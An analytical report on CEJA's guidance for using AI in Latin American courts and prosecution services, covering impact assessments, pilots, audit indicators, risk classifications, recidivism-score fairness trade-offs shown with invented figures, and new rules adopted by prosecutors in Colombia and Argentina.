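The Spanish edition explains the assessment in more detail. It starts with a questionnaire about the system's design, its data, the type of algorithm and the decisions it will support. The answers produce an impact score, as in a tool that the Canadian government uses, and the score determines the controls. CEJA also describes tests:

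- Check the origin, quality and completeness of the data, and whether the court may lawfully use it.
- Look for correlations between sensitive characteristics and the system's output, and run simulations on particular groups of people.
- For generative AI, compare the output with rulings written by people, and use standard prompts to see whether the model invents information.

The English edition omits the score and most of these tests. It adds that the court must reject or switch off a system that violates human rights or causes disproportionate harm, and that workers and outsiders need a way to report problems.

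A pilot on live cases affects real parties before the court has finished assessing the tool. Running the tool on closed files first would avoid this, and the comparison with human rulings would work well on those files.

One of the two pilots CEJA mentions, an Argentine programme, tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on the judge's own work: interpreting and applying the law, analysing testimony and other evidence, drafting rulings, and searching for and analysing case law. CEJA reports that the programme "tested and validated" these uses, but not how often the tools were wrong, how much time they saved or what validation required. The result therefore does little to settle whether Colombia is right to bar staff from using AI to assess evidence or solve legal problems.

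Peru's Mikuna AI is closer to the limited test that CEJA recommends. It handles one type of case, child support claims. It extracts key information from the documents and organizes the parties' data. CEJA gives no results for it either.

### Audits, indicators and an invented example

Once a tool is in use, algorithmic audits check whether new biases have appeared, whether the data still represent the court's cases, and whether the tool still complies with the rules. CEJA recommends publishing the results of assessments and audits, along with a register of all tools in use. Brazil already requires such a register, with a plain-language description and a risk level for each application.

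The court should also write user manuals, train its staff and control the data its models learn from. Pizarro Zúñiga warns that old rulings may rest on repealed laws or come from courts that lacked independence under authoritarian governments, problems that a larger dataset would not fix.

CEJA suggests measuring time saved, the number of actions carried out with the new tools, user satisfaction, the share of staff trained and the rate of adoption. None of these indicators measures errors. The English translation also changes an example in the Spanish edition from enquiries handled through automated channels to "cases resolved", which sounds like automated judging.

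An invented example shows what such indicators could miss. A family court tests a tool that summarizes 1,000 files a month and saves 20 minutes of reading on each. Staff take 12 minutes to check each summary against the file, but later, under pressure, they cut the check to 2 minutes. Suppose 50 of the summaries leave out an important fact, and the long check catches 40 of these while the short check catches 10.

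| Per month (invented figures) | 12-minute check | 2-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time saved | 333 hours | 333 hours |
| Time spent checking | 200 hours | 33 hours |
| Net saving | 133 hours | 300 hours |
| Flawed summaries that reach the judge | 10 | 40 |

On time saved, the short check looks more than twice as good, and the rate of adoption is the same for both. The court would need other measures to see the damage:

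- **Checking time.** A weekly log would show the fall from 12 minutes to 2.
- **Remaining omissions.** People who have not seen the summaries read a random sample of full files, list the important facts and compare them with the checked summaries.
- **Planted errors.** A supervisor deletes an important fact from some summaries of closed cases and counts how many staff notice, which tests for automation bias directly.
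- **Clerks' omissions.** The same count for summaries that clerks wrote shows whether the tool is worse than the current practice.

The sample has to be large enough to reveal rare errors. If the readers find no omissions in 100 files, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30 files a month in this court. A pilot in a single unit limits the harm but may process too few files to provide a large enough sample.

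Reports from courts often lack this kind of information. According to the University of Oxford, one of 20 Colombian judges who tried Microsoft Copilot in 2025 described issuing 20 rulings a week, but that figure does not show whether the rulings were as good as before.

### Missing thresholds, risk table and prices

CEJA sets no threshold for passing a pilot, so the family court could measure everything correctly and still not know whether 10 flawed summaries a month are acceptable. It should set a limit before the pilot starts, because a court that has already paid for a tool will be tempted to accept any result. The clerks' own rate of omissions would be a reasonable maximum.

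The procedure also lacks a worked risk table for courts, although CEJA could have copied the one in the annex to Brazil's resolution, which has five high-risk and eight low-risk categories. A court that borrowed that table would need to look closely at the low-risk category for preparatory tasks, which leaves the same gap for summaries as the EU AI Act.

CEJA draws on guidelines from UNESCO and the Council of Europe but does not use either to fill these gaps. It takes from UNESCO the division between assessment before use and audits afterwards, and the advice to name responsible people and set up interdisciplinary committees. The Council of Europe's 2018 ethical charter mainly supplies principles and a warning about the effect of AI on the development of case law. CEJA's table lists 14 principles, with entries from UNESCO for 12 and from the Council of Europe for 11, but none of them sets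 a pass mark. Of the two, only UNESCO has entries for accountability and proportionality, and only the Council of Europe has one for due process.

Pizarro Zúñiga acknowledges that there is little comparable data on what judiciaries spend on AI, and advises courts to ask one another or request quotes from suppliers. Better figures may come from Brazil, where Article 39 of Resolution 615 requires courts to publish the cost of researching, developing and deploying each AI system and training staff to use it, along with the expected and actual results.

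## Advice to prosecutors and training for judges, 2025 to 2026

In CEJA's *Inteligencia Artificial en los Ministerios Públicos* (2025), the companion to the report on courts, executive director Nataly Ponce writes that the centre takes a broader view of AI for prosecutors than for judges. CEJA wants clear limits on AI in deciding cases, but accepts that it can contribute to prosecutors' core work of investigating and prosecuting crime.

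Part of the reason is the volume of material. A judge mostly works with what the parties present, while a prosecutor may have to find evidence among thousands of bank transfers or millions of image files. The English edition of *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution* (Pizarro Zúñiga, 2026) describes tools that trace laundered money through shell companies, detect images of child abuse, connect the recruitment advertisements of trafficking networks and separate the DNA profiles in a mixed sample. The descriptions rely mainly on police and government agencies and give no error rates. They also cover facial recognition of partly hidden faces, but not what happens to someone the software wrongly identifies.

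Prosecutors also have powers that judges lack. Within limits that vary by country, they can drop a case, agree on compensation for the victim or seek a conviction. Their superiors can issue binding instructions on how to investigate. In return, prosecutors have a duty of objectivity, which means looking for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. CEJA extends this duty to software, which must find both kinds of evidence and give them equal weight. A prosecutor's office could test a tool on closed cases that ended in acquittal by checking whether it finds the document that cleared the accused. The Spanish edition applies the requirement to the AI systems, but the English edition mistakenly applies it to "the court".

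### The risk classification

Pizarro Zúñiga announces a scale of low, medium and high risk, plus a prohibited category, but the example that follows has no medium level:

- **Prohibited:** AI that replaces the prosecutor in a substantive decision or works without human control, such as a system that determines the risk of reoffending with no supervision.
- **High risk:** AI that helps to choose charges, supports a request for pretrial detention, ranks cases or suggests dropping them. Summaries and forecasts that prosecutors use to build a case also belong here.
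- **Low risk:** scheduling, reports, digitization and the removal of names, for which basic records and periodic reviews usually suffice.

The advice on summaries improves on the advice to courts, which left each court to decide how risky summaries are. Another high-risk example is a chatbot that gives victims news of their case, because a violent partner who lives with the victim could impersonate her and learn what she has told the police.

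The missing level matters for work such as transcription. CEJA regards transcription as support that doesn't directly influence the outcome, yet one wrong word in a witness statement could change the statement's meaning. The editions also differ on suggested dismissals. The Spanish edition first describes them as usually low-risk, then raises doubts about their legality, and later lists them as high-risk. The English edition is more consistent and limits the low-risk label to tasks that do not affect how a case proceeds.

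The law usually makes prosecutors personally responsible for dismissals, although support staff often decide them in practice. Pizarro Zúñiga argues that the accused or the victim might be able to challenge a dismissal if no prosecutor really takes part in the decision.

### Searching files, ranking cases and checking instructions

Chile's prosecution service developed Fiscal HeredIA, CEJA's main regional example of AI in investigations. The system processes large volumes of documents, extracts names, bank accounts, email addresses and telephone numbers, and links them across files. Prosecutors can search by exact text to find every appearance of a phone number, or by meaning, so that a search for "threat" might also find a message that reads "you will regret this".

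CEJA gives no figures for the links that Fiscal HeredIA misses or gets wrong, and does not assign it a risk level. It seems high-risk, since prosecutors can build a case on what it finds. Objectivity also depends on how they use it, because a prosecutor who searches only for links to the main suspect will not find the evidence against anyone else.

There is better evidence on a system in Mexico. Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance*, describe a model they built with the prosecutor's office of the state of Zacatecas. The office receives an average of 1,831 new cases a month, formally closes 746 and resolves 217 by alternative means. Each week the model ranks the open cases in the intake unit and lists the 300 most likely to be finished within six months. In tests on past data, an average of 74% of the listed cases did finish in that time.

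That is a good prediction, but it does not show that the lists help anyone, and the team plans a randomized trial to test this. A "finished" case is only one that has left the unit, either because nothing more could be done or because another unit took it over. The list therefore favours cases that are easy to dispose of, which may not be the ones that matter most. If staff follow it, the other cases will wait longer, and future data will seem to confirm that they were unlikely to finish. A second weekly list, of about 1,000 cases with the lowest chance of finishing, could counteract this because supervisors can review them. Many of these cases may have passed the statute of limitations.

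CEJA also proposes using AI to check whether prosecutors follow their superiors' binding instructions. These are often scattered across long technical documents, and a prosecutor with hundreds of cases can't look up every one. The proposal has three parts:

1. The software collects the instructions into one database and looks for contradictions between them.
2. When a new case arrives, it identifies the offence and gives the prosecutor a checklist of mandatory steps.
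3. Afterwards, it compares the case file with the instructions and reports apparent omissions to internal control.

The checklist is probably the safest of these, because the prosecutor can compare each item with the original instruction. The audit could also help victims if it reveals that an office routinely skips a step. But it monitors staff, and CEJA cites research by Brayne and Christin on how such systems can increase stress and reduce professional discretion. CEJA advises offices to involve staff in the design and not to use the tools for punishment, though that may be hard to sustain when the output lists who broke which rule.

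### Recidivism scores

A recidivism score estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Prosecutors could use one when they decide whether to request pretrial detention. Pizarro Zúñiga hopes scores would make these requests less dependent on intuition and stigma, so that detention remains a last resort. CEJA would classify the scores as a high-risk use and allow them under supervision, but it points out three problems with the data.

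The first is selective policing. If police stop people in one neighbourhood more often, they will record more offences there, and a model trained on those records will reflect where the police looked. A model built to predict theft but not corruption also directs attention to poorer suspects.

Such a model can then create a feedback loop. A high score for a neighbourhood brings more patrols, the patrols produce more arrests, and the arrests raise the next score, even if people there commit no more crimes than before.

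The third problem is missing information. A judge may detain one defendant for hostile behaviour at the hearing and release another with an identical record. The data do not include the behaviour, and nobody can observe whether the detained person would have reoffended if released. The model therefore learns mostly from people who seemed safe enough to release, and may underestimate the risk from others with the same record.

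Pizarro Zúñiga adds that even well-calibrated models can be biased, particularly if they fail to adjust for base rates (the share of each group that reoffends). An invented example shows that a difficulty remains even when a model does adjust. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 60% of the people the model flags reoffend, as do 10% of those it does not flag. If *f* is the number of people flagged in a group, then 0.6*f* + 0.1(1,000 − *f*) must equal the number who reoffend. The model therefore flags 800 people in group A and 200 in group B.

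| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffend | 480 | 120 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 320 | 80 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 20 | 80 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 180 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 320 of 500 (64%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 20 of 500 (4%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A flag means the same in both groups, so a prosecutor could call the model fair. But a person in group A who will not reoffend has a 64% chance of being flagged, compared with 10% in group B, so a defence lawyer could call it unfair with equal justification. The gap arises because the model reflects the groups' different base rates exactly, not because it fails to adjust for them. As long as the base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can equalize both kinds of error and also keep the meaning of a flag, and of its absence, the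 same in both groups. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness should come first, and CEJA does not recommend one.

Selective policing makes the choice harder. Suppose half of each group reoffends, but the police record every reoffender in group A and only 40% of those in group B. The recorded base rates would again be 50% and 20%, the table would look the same, and no one could tell from the data that the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

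Pizarro Zúñiga cites *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) for the point about base rates. The arithmetic does not depend on that study, which is better known for a result more favourable to algorithms. In simulations based on bail decisions in New York City, releasing defendants according to a model's predictions reduced crime without increasing detention, or reduced detention without increasing crime. CEJA's discussion of scores omits this result. Gains in a simulation may not carry over to real courtrooms, however, since the later review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that scores had at most modest effects on judges' decisions.

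The report's reference list needed another check before publication. In both editions, five of the twelve entries link to a Google search instead of the document. One entry, a 2024 systematic review by Lee, Bradford and Posch of whether predictive policing works, still has an editing note in Spanish about matching it to the metadata of its digital identifier. Neither edition discusses the review. The errors are signs of careless editing, but they do not show that the cited works are unreliable or how the list was compiled.

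### Prosecutors' own rules in Colombia and Argentina

Two national prosecution services adopted binding rules on AI in 2026. In Colombia, the Fiscalía General de la Nación's resolution of 6 April, *Por medio de la cual se adopta la política de uso responsable*, covers all the service's staff and contractors. In Argentina, the Ministerio Público Fiscal adopted *Resolución PGN 64/26* on 4 September. The table compares how the two resolutions and CEJA's example treat some common uses of AI.

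| Use of AI | CEJA | Colombia | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone to charge someone or drop a case | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not allowed, since AI may not replace legal judgment |
| Summarizing a case file | High risk | High risk | Apparently limited risk, like language models in general |
| Sorting criminal complaints | High risk if it affects the outcome | High risk | No example |
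| Transcribing a recording | Routine support | Medium risk | No example |
| Facial recognition | No example | No example | High risk, as a biometric system |

Colombia's risk scale covers what CEJA's leaves out. It rates transcription and the extraction of text from scans as medium-risk, because an inaccuracy can alter the meaning of the source. It rates the extraction of names and other entities from documents as high-risk, which would cover a system like Fiscal HeredIA. The sensitivity of the data and the extent of use can raise the level further. Staff may use only approved tools, must check every result against its sources before it enters a proceeding, and must record that they used AI.

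Argentina's risk scale is less useful to a prosecutor because none of its examples concerns charges, detention or dismissals. Its examples of unacceptable risk are mass surveillance, manipulation of behaviour and social scoring, and its high-risk examples include hiring and access to public services. CEJA's example would have been a better starting point, but the Argentine procedure requires an office to consider whether simpler software could solve the problem, a step missing from CEJA's procedure for courts. Like CEJA, the Ministerio Público Fiscal prefers in-house development and requires an impact assessment before adoption. It also bars staff from entering case data into public AI tools until it issues specific rules on individual use.

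The Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Relevamiento institucional sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) shows why that ban was urgent. It reports survey answers from 2,339 people, almost 40% of the Argentine service, collected in August and September 2025. About a third had used AI at work. Of these, 73% used free versions and 23% paid for a subscription themselves. Nearly a third of the users had used it for formal opinions. Participation was voluntary, so the figures may not represent the whole staff.

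Only 0.4% of users said they copied AI answers unchanged, while 96% said they revised them or wrote their own text. The resolution goes too far in treating this as proof that human supervision is already an established practice, because people rarely admit to careless work and the survey did not measure how many errors users caught.

Prosecutors elsewhere have no settled model for using AI. When the Consultative Council of European Prosecutors, or CCPE (2025), collected answers from 31 European states, most reported that their prosecutors did not generally use AI or were at an early stage, and few had legislation specifically on its use by prosecutors. Finland's prosecution service was stricter than CEJA in prohibiting the use of AI to draft official decisions.

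### Training

Rules that depend on human review work only if people are able to do that review. Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* cites a UNESCO survey of judges in which 44% had used AI tools for work but only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training. In the Argentine survey, 89.4% of respondents had received no AI training from outside the service. Respondents most often requested training on practical uses of AI in their own work, followed by ways to check what it produces.

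One of the two responses CEJA planned for 2025 was the project for Peru's judiciary with the US State Department. The project was to train 100 judges to use mobile applications and AI, and to study how judiciaries across the region use such technology. It is unclear whether the training took place or the study was completed. CEJA describes its annual plan as flexible, so the plan alone does not show that either happened.

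The other response was a new range of courses, with AI among the subjects. A regional programme, "Artificial Intelligence and Justice Systems: Ethical Perspectives, Regulations, and International Experiences", completed its second edition in 2026. According to CEJA, it was full, with more than 40 participants from courts, prosecution services, public defenders' offices, universities and civil society in ten Latin American countries. The teachers included Pizarro Zúñiga, Elen Irazabal Arana from Spain, Pablo Viollier and Richard Weber from Chile, Juliana Vivar Vera from Mexico and Jonathan A. Polansky from Argentina.

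CEJA says the course provides conceptual, technical and ethical tools, but its announcement does not include an evaluation. Full enrolment shows that there was demand for the course but does not show what participants learned, which a test with planted errors, given before and after the course, would measure. The course was also small, reaching about 40 people in ten countries, while CEJA's 2025 plan included training for 520 judges and staff in Panama on civil justice reform.

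### Influence and the next plan

There is little public evidence that courts, prosecutors or the OAS have applied CEJA's advice on AI. Neither the Colombian nor the Argentine resolution cites it. The Colombian resolution refers to the Colombian judiciary's agreement on AI and to definitions from UNESCO and the OECD. The Argentine resolution also cites UNESCO and the OECD, along with the OAS's guidelines on data and AI, but does not mention CEJA, the inter-American system's specialized centre on justice.

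Missing citations are weak evidence against influence, since drafters do not list everything they read. Colombian officials were already approving their text in February 2026, soon after CEJA published its reports. The similarities do not show that CEJA influenced the two services, because all three drew on many of the same international documents. The course is a more direct channel for influence because it brought together officials from both countries and eight others, but no evidence yet links it to a change in any institution's rules.

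CEJA's current strategic plan runs from 2022 to 2026. The centre has opened a consultation on its priorities for the next four years and invited contributions from people with experience of justice in the region. It has not yet announced what role AI will have in those priorities.
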